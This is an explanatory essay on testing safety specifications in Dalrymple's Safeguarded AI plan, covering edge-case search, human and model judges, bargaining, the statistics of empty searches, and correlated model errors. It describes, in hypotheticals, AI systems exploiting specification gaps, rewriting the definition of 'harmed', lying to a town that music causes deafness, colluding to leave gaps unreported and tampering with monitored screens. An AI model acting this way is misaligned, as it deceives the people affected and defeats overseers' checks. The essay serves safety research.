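Developers could run an optimiser on a reward in the same way before they train the system they intend to use. For a simple reward, arithmetic is enough. The concert hall's reward gives one point per minute of music, so the highest possible score is 1,440 points a day. A system gets that score by playing music day and night at any level up to 80 decibels. One of these optimal solutions is a constant 79 decibels, the case from the first round that damaged people's hearing.

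For a reward that is too complicated to analyse, developers could train a small policy that takes little compute in the world model and show people the trajectories that score best. These are the cases a system is most likely to produce, so people's judgments of them would be more useful than judgments of random trajectories. If the trajectories are bad, the developers lose only the small policy, because they have not yet deployed a system.

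But a weak optimiser may miss loopholes that a stronger one would find, such as a chemical reaction or a form of persuasion. Checkers can prevent another exploit, in which a system changes the definitions in its specification. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark whose checker accepts a proof only if the statement, and every definition it depends on, is identical to a trusted copy. The equivalent for a desire would be to stop a system from changing the definition of "harmed". This check protects bad definitions as well as good ones, so Bloom also reviewed the machine-written statements himself.

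### When a repair has several candidates

A bad case shows that the specification has to change, but there are often several ways to change it. Erdős problem 978 is about whether a certain polynomial takes infinitely many values that no high power divides. Several attempts to formalise it turned up exceptions, and conditions were added one after another, including that the polynomial's degree isn't a power of two. Problem 741 depends on the word "density", which has several technical meanings. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent proved the claim under one meaning and disproved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third. These results show that the choice of meaning matters, but not which one Erdős had in mind.

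Mathematicians were unsure whether Problem 124 needed any repair. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on the version in *Formal Conjectures*, which included an extra condition by mistake. Aristotle found a proof that didn't need the condition. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started on a forum for Lean users, Bloom then pointed out that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had proved the easier one. The proof was short and did not address the harder version, which appeared in the original paper.

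Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key condition, which made the problem follow from a known result. Bloom also thought Erdős might have written the problem down wrongly, but noticed that the original paper, by Erdős and three colleagues, doesn't mention the easy solution. That is weak evidence that they overlooked it, in which case Erdős may have meant the easier question as he wrote it. Erdős died in 1996, so he can't confirm which version he intended.

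## Who decides that people are unhappy

Most of the people whose desires a specification describes are alive and can answer questions, unlike Erdős. The search for edge cases needs them to judge every trajectory it finds. Their judgments depend on what "unhappy" means, and people often disagree.

### Three meanings of "unhappy"

Suppose a system has to keep the sound at everyone's ears below 80 decibels. The easiest way is to have no live music, so it tells the residents of a town, falsely, that live music causes deafness at any volume. Twenty years later, nobody in the town misses concerts. Whether people are unhappy with this trajectory depends on the meaning of the word:

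- The people in the case feel bad. These residents don't, because they are content with their quiet town.
- People who see a description of the case disapprove. Concert lovers elsewhere might well call a town without live music intolerable.
- People would disapprove after informed reflection. If the residents learned the truth, heard some concerts and thought it over, they might decide that they like the quiet but object to the lie.

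The repair depends on which verdict is used. If only the residents' feelings count, the specification needs no repair. The outsiders' disapproval suggests adding a requirement to hold concerts, which the residents turn out not to want. Only the considered verdict leads to a desideratum against deceiving people.

Feelings are a poor guide to safety, because a solver could ensure that nobody in a town feels bad by killing all the residents. Desire theories of welfare are a better guide. They hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, even if they never find out whether they got it. Killing the residents frustrates their desire to live, and lying to them frustrates any desire they have to know the truth.

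But desires adjust to circumstances. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the argument of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. People who have lived with oppression or poverty for years may want very little. A system can therefore extinguish an unsatisfied desire instead of satisfying it, and a search that counts only unsatisfied desires would score both outcomes the same.

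Some philosophers accept part of this result. Christoph Fehige argues that creating an extra desire and satisfying it does no good, and that what matters is having no frustrated desires. By that standard, a town that never wanted concerts is no worse off than a town that wants them and gets them. Nussbaum instead listed ten central capabilities that everyone should have, whatever they have come to want. Her list resembles desiderata that somebody writes without asking the people concerned. Sen objected that people need different capabilities for a fulfilling life.

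Another option is to count only the desires that would survive informed reflection. This works if people are wrong about a fact, as the residents are about deafness. Tan and colleagues point out that it doesn't help with deeper changes in what people value. Suppose a resident who goes to concerts for a year comes to love music, and an equally well-informed neighbour who spends the year in silence comes to love silence. Neither has made a mistake, so there is no single answer to what people would want after reflection.

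### Preferences as evidence

Tan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is useful as evidence of what someone values.

They distinguish what would be best for a person, what that person prefers all things considered, and the preference that a particular method of asking elicits. Most users might say that they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories. That is good evidence about their enjoyment, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should build the model, since it leaves out the copyright holders. The same person can likewise give different answers to "Would you like to live in this town?" and "Should a system be allowed to do this to a town?" An elicitor that looks for missing prohibitions should ask the second question.

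Tan and colleagues want each AI system to follow negotiated standards rather than preferences. The standards should suit the system's role, and everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate them. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the rules of the road. Their criticism applies less to Dalrymple's method than to a system that learns a reward from people's choices, because a list of prohibitions resembles a set of negotiated standards. Their argument suggests asking people why they reject a case, because the next desideratum has to express that reason. But people can hardly evaluate a proposed standard without looking at what it permits, so negotiated standards would also need verdicts on cases.

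### People as judges

People can judge a description in a minute, and the description can cover something that nobody could ethically stage, such as the fire with the silenced alarm. However, people judge only what the description mentions, and its wording can affect their answer. A parent who reads that the room stays at 20 degrees with the fan on may not think about the fan's noise.

A trial would reveal the loud fan on the first night. But nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe, and a trial of the 40-year hum would take 40 years. People in a long trial may also adapt to the hum, as the residents did. Tan and colleagues also cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people's stated preferences about an experience can depend on when they are asked.

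The closest thing to a trial of informed reflection is a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organisers poll a representative sample of the public, give the participants time and information to consider the issue, and poll them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially, in ways that are hard to predict from the first poll. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed three large deliberative polls and found that participants' opinions shifted relative to one another instead of all moving in the same direction. A project therefore can't estimate people's considered verdicts by adding a fixed correction to their first ones.

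### Models that predict what a group would say

A search that finds thousands of cases for every draft would give any panel too many to judge, so a project would want a model to predict most of the panel's verdicts. Researchers have worked on such predictions for years. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the early system Delphi learned from 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly by educated Americans. Larger models later matched people's average choices in dilemmas about self-driving cars. However, when people only tended to prefer one option, the models chose it almost every time, and how well they agreed with people depended on the language of the prompt.

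Newer models predict everyday American norms very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans rated the appropriateness of 50 of them from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to those averages than any single participant's ratings were. GPT-5 beat 97.8% of the participants. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they had to estimate the average while the participants only gave their own ratings.

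The models' mistakes were sometimes large. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4 on average. Different companies' models also tended to make the same mistakes, so a vote among several models would miss many of them.

The results are worse where people disagree more. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave GPT-6 Sol descriptions of 640 invented Koreans and had it answer eight policy questions as each of them. Its answers differed from national surveys by an average of 29 percentage points per demographic group. It correctly predicted which of two groups favoured a policy more in the surveys in only 49 of 110 comparisons, and none of the five other models was right in a majority. Models may do better on norms that most people share and often write about. But many edge cases will be contested, because people would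 probably have prohibited the obvious ones already.

The errors can also favour particular groups. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable to 26 models and 500 people, about half of whom gave their view of what is reasonable and the rest their view of the ideal. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's but usually varied less. Several were also kinder to governments and companies:

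| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant may wait for trial | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. The models gave their own answers rather than predicting other people's, so a prompt that asks for a prediction might do better. Unless a model judge's verdicts are checked against the views of the people affected, it could approve a trajectory in which an institution treats them in ways they would object to.

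### Models that predict what one person would say

An average can hide the people an edge case harms most. If a hum bothers only the one resident in fifty with sensitive hearing, a model that predicts the average verdict will predict that the hum is acceptable. Researchers have therefore built "digital twins", language models that answer as a particular person after reading a lot about them.

The most encouraging results come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they revised in November 2026 using Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also completed surveys. The model then predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

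| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everybody | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins therefore covered about two-thirds of the distance between giving everybody the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. Their accuracy differed by 5.2 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups and by 2.7 points between levels of education. These gaps were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. But in games with real money, the extra information didn't help. The twins' choices were about as far from people's as the sample average was, partly because they were too rational.

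Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and compared the resulting twins with the real people in 19 new studies, which covered 1,784 people and 164 outcomes. On a measure where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.63, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only demographic details and 0.734 when given nothing about the person. For a typical outcome, the correlation between twins' and people's answers was only 0.20. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The twins were less accurate on political questions and questions where people care how their answers make them look.

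The model in that study is old, but newer models Peng and colleagues tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The studies' results probably also differ because of the questions they asked. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes people already held, and had other information about those attitudes, whereas Peng and colleagues often asked about unfamiliar situations. Edge cases are unfamiliar almost by definition, so the weaker results may be the better guide to them.

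Predictions can match a group's average without being accurate about the individuals in it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that if you shuffled a set of perfect predictions among the people, the average would still be perfect, but the predictions would contain no information about any individual. When they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies, they found that LLM digital twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires.

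A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models judged a case of whistleblowing much as people did but attributed different motives to the whistleblower. This is only one scenario, but mistaken reasons would matter when repairing a specification. If a model rejected the town without music because of the missing concerts, but people objected for a different reason, the model would propose the wrong desideratum.

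One compromise is to let models judge the cases they are confident about and leave the rest to people. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a model imitating a particular person answered for them when its confidence was above 75%, which covered 51.1% of the questions. On a seven-point scale, its confident answers were off by 0.97 points on average, compared with 1.22 for all its answers. People then have to answer only about half the questions, but an error of one point can turn mild approval into indifference. It would be safer to have people judge every case that might involve serious injury, however confident the model is.

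### Predicting the result of reflection

Jang and colleagues also tested whether models can predict what people think after deliberating. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after studying the arguments, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

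Each of six models played 498 of the real respondents, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. Before any discussion, support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After three rounds of debate in groups of six, it ranged from 31% to 49%, so every model ended with a majority against resuming, the opposite of the real result. Agents that weren't shown each other's arguments ended with nearly the same level of support, which suggests that much of the change had little to do with the debate. All six models gave the real result correctly when the researchers asked for it directly.

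The profiles had little detail and the debates were much shorter than the real session, so richer simulations might predict verdicts better. For now, there is little reason to trust a model's prediction of the verdict people would reach on a contested question after careful thought. The simulated debates produced varied arguments on both sides, which human judges could read before giving their own verdicts.

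### When people disagree

Even with perfect predictions, people would still disagree about which trajectories are acceptable. The strictest rule is to put a trajectory in W only if everyone accepts it. But if each of 1,000 people independently rejected a random 1% of trajectories, the chance that all of them would accept a given trajectory would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Giving everyone a veto is workable for ruling out catastrophes, which almost everyone rejects, but it would also forbid nearly everything else.

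Majority rule has the opposite weakness. Tan and colleagues point out that if most of the people who judge a system's outputs don't notice a certain form of discrimination, the system will discriminate in that way. They suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. For the concert hall, that would mean giving more weight to the people who live next door.

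Dalrymple's plan leaves conflicts to bargaining, and Turan and colleagues name the method they would use, Nash bargaining. It applies to the choice of a policy and not to the verdict on a single case. Each person rates every policy x with a number called a utility, u(x). Everyone also has a fallback utility d, which is what they get if they reach no agreement. Among the policies that leave nobody below their fallback, two people, A and B, choose the one with the largest value of

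(u_A(x) − d_A) × (u_B(x) − d_B)

The product is zero if either person gains nothing, so a large gain for one can't make up for no gain for the other.

Suppose Ana loves concerts, Ben loves quiet, and they have to agree on how often the hall opens. Turan and colleagues use a fallback called "Random Dictator", which picks one person at random to decide alone. Ana would choose concerts every night and Ben would choose none, so each has an expected utility of 5. Another fallback could be an old licence that allows concerts every night until nine o'clock, which is worth 8 to Ana and 2 to Ben.

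| Policy | Ana | Ben | Product with Random Dictator (5, 5) | Product with the old licence (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | 10 | 0 | Ben refuses | Ben refuses |
| Four nights a week | 9 | 5 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Two nights a week | 7 | 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Ana refuses |
| Never | 0 | 10 | Ana refuses | Ana refuses |

Ana and Ben agree on two nights a week if the fallback is Random Dictator, and on four if it is the old licence. Their wishes are the same in both cases, but Ana has less to lose under the licence if the talks fail. If the fallback were a closed hall, Ben would already have his 10, so the hall would stay closed.

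The older alternative is to add up the utilities, which a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports. If people and the AI all satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Choosing the weights is difficult because it requires comparing one person's utility with another's. With equal weights, two nights also has the highest total, 15 points. But if Ana multiplies all her ratings by ten, the "every night" option wins with 100 points. Nash bargaining still chooses two nights, because multiplying her ratings and her fallback by ten multiplies every product by ten.

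Ana can still gain by lying about how her ratings compare. When no single policy is ideal, Turan and colleagues allow a lottery over the policies under which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. If Ana claims that two nights are worth only 4 to her, the best lottery gives four nights a 60% chance and two nights a 40% chance. Her true expected utility rises from 7 to 8.2, while Ben's falls from 8 to 6.2. Lotteries suit concert schedules because the hall can alternate between schedules. They are much harder to accept for safety rules, because people on the losing side might die.

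### What ARIA funded

In an October 2024 funding call, Dalrymple's programme at ARIA offered £3.4m for up to 18 months of work on how society should govern Safeguarded AI. The programme asked for tools that help representative groups deliberate about safety specifications, and for bargaining methods that can handle irreconcilable differences. It also cited *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* among works on the limits of existing approaches.

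Engineers already use societal risk curves for nuclear power and aviation. For each number of deaths, such a curve shows how often society would tolerate an accident at least that deadly. Two people can agree about which trajectories are catastrophic and still disagree about how improbable those trajectories must be.

Dalrymple's programme chose six teams. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick works on aggregating safety preferences with social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications that people write through deliberation. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute work on better formal models of society. The other three projects cover AI that follows the law, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety while preserving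 privacy. The call also set aside £1m for a later phase to evaluate how Safeguarded AI systems affect society.

### Who is at the table

A common objection to bargaining is that it makes the outcome depend on who takes part rather than on what is good. Suppose Cleo lives next to the hall and rates the four policies 0, 1, 5 and 10, from concerts every night to none. If Ana and Ben bargain without her, they choose two nights a week. If she joins and Random Dictator remains the fallback, the best agreement is to hold concerts on two nights in about 57% of weeks and none in the rest. The outcome changes even though the concerts are the same. Future generations and the baby whose room started this discussion can't join any negotiation.

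Being included in the bargaining isn't always enough, because people can get used to bad conditions and then get a worse deal because they expect less. This is the problem of adaptive preferences. Suppose Ben has lived with the noise for so long that he now rates four nights at 9 and two nights at 9.5. The product is then 4 × 4 = 16 for four nights and 2 × 4.5 = 9 for two, so he gets four nights.

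Defenders can reply that somebody always decides what is good, and that bargaining at least makes the participants and the fallback visible, so others can challenge them. Tan and colleagues similarly defend agreement, arguing that people are unlikely ever to agree on one scale for ranking all outcomes but may agree on standards that let them live together. People don't need to agree about a system that affects only its owner, as a heater does. Designers could consider what absent people would have agreed to.

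This reply helps, but it doesn't remove the ethical question. Tan and colleagues want the agreement to start from a fair position, and perhaps to include only terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Somebody has to judge what is fair and reasonable before the bargaining starts, and in the example that judgement determined the choice between two nights and four. The problem is much smaller for catastrophes, which nearly everyone in any negotiation would reject, than for a specification that is supposed to leave people satisfied.

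## What it shows when the search finds nothing

Suppose the people whose verdicts count review 30,000 trajectories that satisfy the specification and accept every one. Either the specification is sufficient or the search missed trajectories they would reject, and the result looks the same either way. The conclusions people can draw depend on how the search selected its trajectories and how the eventual system will select its own.

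### Random cases

Let p be the share of edge cases among the trajectories that the search could draw. If it draws n of them at random and independently of each other, the chance that it finds no edge case is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An empty search makes large values of p implausible. To find the largest value it leaves open, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

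This is the "rule of three", and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 30,000 cases, the bound is 1 in 10,000. If more than 1 in 10,000 trajectories were edge cases, a search of this size would find at least one more than 95% of the time.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The rule of three gives a higher upper bound of three per million miles at 95% confidence. The confidence for one per million is only 63%, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the conclusion may stop holding if conditions change, for example if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them.

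The bound also holds only if people recognise every edge case they see. If they overlook half, the search detects edge cases at a rate of only p/2, and the bound doubles to 6/n.

### A system that picks its own cases

A deployed system doesn't draw its plans at random. Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 exploits a gap in the specification, and an optimiser examines 100,000 plans before choosing one. The chance that none of them exploits the gap is

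(1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005

The optimiser therefore meets at least one such plan with a probability of 99.995%, and on average it meets ten. Whether it chooses one depends on how much the gap helps. Suppose the scores of the plans follow a bell curve, and exploiting the gap adds a fixed bonus to a plan's score:

| Bonus, in standard deviations | Chance that the best plan exploits the gap |
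|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 95% |

If a gap in the specification doesn't help with the task, the system is no more likely to use it than random testing would suggest. For example, a system rewarded for music gains nothing by making the concert hall smell of paint, but it gains a lot by playing all night.

A random search would need to be very large to rule out the helpful gaps. To keep the optimiser's chance of meeting one below 1%, p has to be below 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30 million random cases without a failure, which is 300 times as many as the optimiser examines. Even this estimate is too low, because real optimisers build on partial successes and can reach plans that a random search would almost never draw.

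### Testers that miss the same cases

Using language models to look for gaps can make a project's search less random. But the model that wrote the specification and the model that tests it may have been trained on much the same text, so the tests may miss what the specification leaves out.

One remedy is to use several different models, but recent measurements suggest that language models' failures are far from independent. Two safeguards that each fail at most once in n cases will fail together at most once in n² cases if their failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a group of different models detecting malicious inputs could provide this kind of protection.

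Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same claims, and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models' error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that share is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula also applies to testers who miss edge cases. If one tester misses 10% of them and another misses 5%, they both miss the same 0.5% when their errors are independent, and the same 5% when their errors overlap as much as possible. Using one way of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. If the two testers' errors were correlated this much, both would miss 2.9% of edge cases if they came from the same family and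 2.2% if they came from different families. Choosing a tester from another family would therefore help a little, but the shared misses would still be more than four times as common as with independent errors.

The benefit was even less clear in the actual measurements. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, while pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. A second way of reading the models' activity reversed the order, with 8.4% within families and 8.9% between them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a project would gain more from picking accurate testers than from picking testers from different families.

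Stronger models may share even more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate two models are, the more they tend to agree when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some overlap between an OpenAI model and Claude models on 46 hard science questions, but the sample is too small to be strong evidence.

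Language models often make the same mistakes, but a search for edge cases needs only one of them to notice a problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. That is little help in an exam, where nobody knows which model to believe, but in a search any model can pass a suspicious case to people, who then decide. These people also have to read all the false alarms.

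Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no human verdicts. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share an error. When applied to the models' text answers and corrected for their tendency to say yes, this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It misses errors where both models consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite. An elicitor could similarly ask people whether they would accept a trajectory and, separately, whether they would reject it.

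These studies used questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often models overlook the same gap in a list of desiderata. They also cover only unintentional mistakes, but a group of models might deliberately leave a gap unreported. Eric Drexler, whose work gave the architecture its name, argued that designers can make such collusion very unlikely. Dalrymple accepted this argument in the discussion under his 2022 plan, and thought that preventing collusion would take careful design and large groups of models.

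### Cases that the model can't express

Even perfectly independent testers will miss a problem if the world model has no term for it. A reader of Kolly and Segerie's explanation asked how the approach would work for a very modest guarantee, that a screen always shows which programs are running on a computer. A system could tamper with the screen through a security flaw nobody has discovered. Does the world model have to contain every undiscovered flaw?

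Another reader answered that the model only has to be cautious. If the model can't rule out that an action exploits an unknown flaw, training penalises the action, and the system learns to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. This answer works for flaws of a kind that people can anticipate, even if they can't list them. A system could satisfy a specification that asked only for safety by doing nothing. But if the system also has to be useful, training would penalise many useful actions, because few of them are simple enough for the model to rule out every surprise.

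Dalrymple's 2024 thesis adds a second safeguard, software that compares incoming data with the world model while the system runs and raises an alarm if they disagree. The system should also have a backup policy, with stronger guarantees but worse performance, to switch to when it can't verify the main one. Such monitoring catches errors only in the variables that the sensors measure. In the baby's room, it would raise no alarm if the fan kept everyone awake, because the temperature would still match the model.

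Errors that the monitor misses also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification in a world model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Over k steps, the policy meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Three weeks at one step a minute is 30,240 steps, so this lower bound is 97% if ε is one in a million and about 5% if ε is one in 10,000.

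They answer the general worry about world models by saying that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but a tester can only question the beliefs that somebody wrote down, which don't include the missing variable.

### Cases that people can't judge

A search may find a real edge case and show it to people who don't see what is wrong with it. Suppose a system changes how a country's banks lend to each other, and the change causes a crisis years later. Most people shown the change wouldn't know whether to object.

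It is safest to count every case that people can't judge as a rejection and to forbid it. Counting such cases as acceptances, or leaving them out, makes the statistics misleading. Suppose people can't judge 600 of the 30,000 random cases and accept the other 29,400. Among the cases people can judge, the bound on the rate of edge cases is still about 1 in 10,000. But the 600 might all be edge cases, so the overall rate could be around 2%, 200 times the bound.

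Forbidding everything people don't understand would also rule out much of what makes a powerful system useful, such as a new drug that works in an unfamiliar way. A milder rule is to ask people about the outcome instead of the plan. People who can't follow the banking reform can still judge a future in which a tenth of the population loses its savings, provided the world model predicts it.

Dalrymple's plan helps here by requiring a world model that a group of humans fully understands, the way people understand existing science. But people can understand every term in a model and still fail to understand a plan with thousands of steps, just as chess players who know all the rules can lose to a move whose purpose they missed.

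### An optimiser that is stronger than the tester

The system that eventually looks for a policy may be much more capable than the models that tested the specification. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, raised this objection in a comment under Dalrymple's 2022 plan. He described the aim as finding a logical statement whose proof would solve a practical problem, such as putting strawberries on a plate. Any system that can find a policy satisfying the statement also puts adversarial pressure on the statement, even if the system isn't hostile.

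Developers could respond by testing the specification with the strong optimiser itself, inside the simulation, and repairing it after each round of training. People would then only have to find the edge cases in F that the trained policy would bring about.

The weakness of this reply is that each round also tests how well people can spot policies that exploit a gap. With the same error rate, they protect less well against a stronger optimiser. Suppose they catch 90% of the policies that exploit a gap and pass all the others. If half of the trained policies exploit a gap, 9% of those that pass do too. If the optimiser is good enough at finding gaps that 99% of the trained policies exploit one, the figure is 91%.

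Dalrymple expected that if one of his hypotheses was wrong, people would notice before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is plausible for the hypothesis that people can build the world model, since they will know if they can't, but less so for the hypothesis that the desiderata are sufficient, because a search that finds nothing may be the only evidence anyone gets. He did strongly favour using automated red-teamers to look for holes in the desiderata. He also had three answers to the pressure from the optimiser.

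### Bounds over a set of world models

Dalrymple's main answer is to require a guarantee that holds in many world models at once. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. People use one when they can't say how likely each model is.

Suppose a system can heat the baby's room with a gas heater or an electric one. In model A, the chimney carries all the exhaust away. In model B, wind sometimes pushes carbon monoxide back into the room. The table gives the chance that someone suffers a serious injury in one winter, per 100,000:

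| Heater | Model A | Model B | Average if A is 99.5% likely | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 1 | 1,000 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Electric | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the limit is 10 in 100,000, the gas heater passes on the average but fails in the worst case, while the electric heater passes both. Unlike the worst case, the average depends on somebody's guess that model A is 99.5% likely, and a wrong guess could let an optimiser select gas because it is cheap. Any weighted average of the two models gives a risk somewhere between theirs, so the engineers only have to check A and B.

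Soares similarly explained the hope that, for any harmful policy, some model in the set would represent the harm, so the policy would fail the test. The set can't contain every conceivable model, because even the electric heater kills somebody in some of them, so no policy would pass. He told Dalrymple that much of the plan's work was finding a set broad enough to represent the harms but narrow enough to let some policies pass, and that if this was possible, a toy example should exist. According to Soares, Dalrymple agreed and said it was on his list.

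Kolly and Segerie proposed building a toy version of the video game *Super Mario* with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that uses such sets. A reader who had studied the theory for half a year replied that he had no idea what this could mean. A working example would be much better evidence than any of these arguments.

Credal sets protect against a world model that predicts the wrong trajectory, but not against a specification that allows a bad one. If the parent's rules mention only temperature, the electric heater satisfies them despite its loud fan in model A, model B and every mixture of the two. Adding a model helps with the specification only if the model introduces a new variable that leads somebody to notice what the rules omit.

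### Shorter runs and exact solvers

Dalrymple's second answer is to limit how long policies run. In Kolly and Segerie's account, the main policy might run for a week and the narrow agents under it for a minute. This limits the damage from a gap that people notice, but it does little about selection, because the optimiser has already chosen the policy during training, perhaps as the best of a billion candidates.

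They also mention deploying several policies that have to agree before anything happens, like the triple computers in some aircraft. This protects against a fault in one policy, but policies trained on the same specification may all exploit the same gap.

Dalrymple's third answer is that some solvers rely on AI for speed but not for correctness. One method, branch and bound, proves a limit by dividing the possible situations into pieces and proving the limit for each piece. Suppose the risk at a setting x between 0 and 1 is x(1 − x), and engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 0.3. Over the whole range, x and 1 − x can each be as large as 1, so multiplying these maximums gives a limit of 1, which is too high. For the piece from 0.4 to 0.5, x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x is at most 0.6, so the risk is at most 0.3. The same calculation works for all ten pieces of this width, which completes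 the proof.

A language model can suggest where to cut. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the solver calculates the limit for each piece itself. Dalrymple also thinks AIs in this role have little opportunity to work together against people or gain power. Kolly and Segerie report that such techniques let researchers verify neural networks of a million neurons in 2022, up from about a hundred in 2017.

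When a solver of this kind finishes without finding a case, it proves that the model contains no case of the kind it was looking for, which is a much stronger result than a random search that finds nothing. Engineers could prove, for example, that no trajectory in F exposes anyone to a one-second sound above 120 decibels. But they have to state the bad event first, so they can't use a solver to search for cases in which people would be unhappy for a reason nobody has thought of.

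### The robot factory and other doubts

The reviewer who doubted that anyone could prove a robot factory safe wanted to see Dalrymple's plan applied to something concrete. The reviewer asked how to run a superhumanly efficient factory that makes robots and prove that it is safe. Such a factory seemed to the reviewer a minimal requirement for useful AI. The reviewer asked the same question about household robots, software that people run on their own computers, and objects that an AI designs for manufacture.

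This is a good example because most of the possible harm happens outside the factory. A search could examine every trajectory on the factory floor, find no injury, and miss what the robots do after somebody buys them. The world model has to cover homes, streets and people's attempts to misuse the robots as well. The reviewer conceded that Dalrymple often had more specific proposals in conversation, but didn't find that they changed much. Like Soares, the reviewer wanted small prototypes that test the most doubtful steps, and expected them to fail.

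Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the *Perseverance* rover on Mars, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

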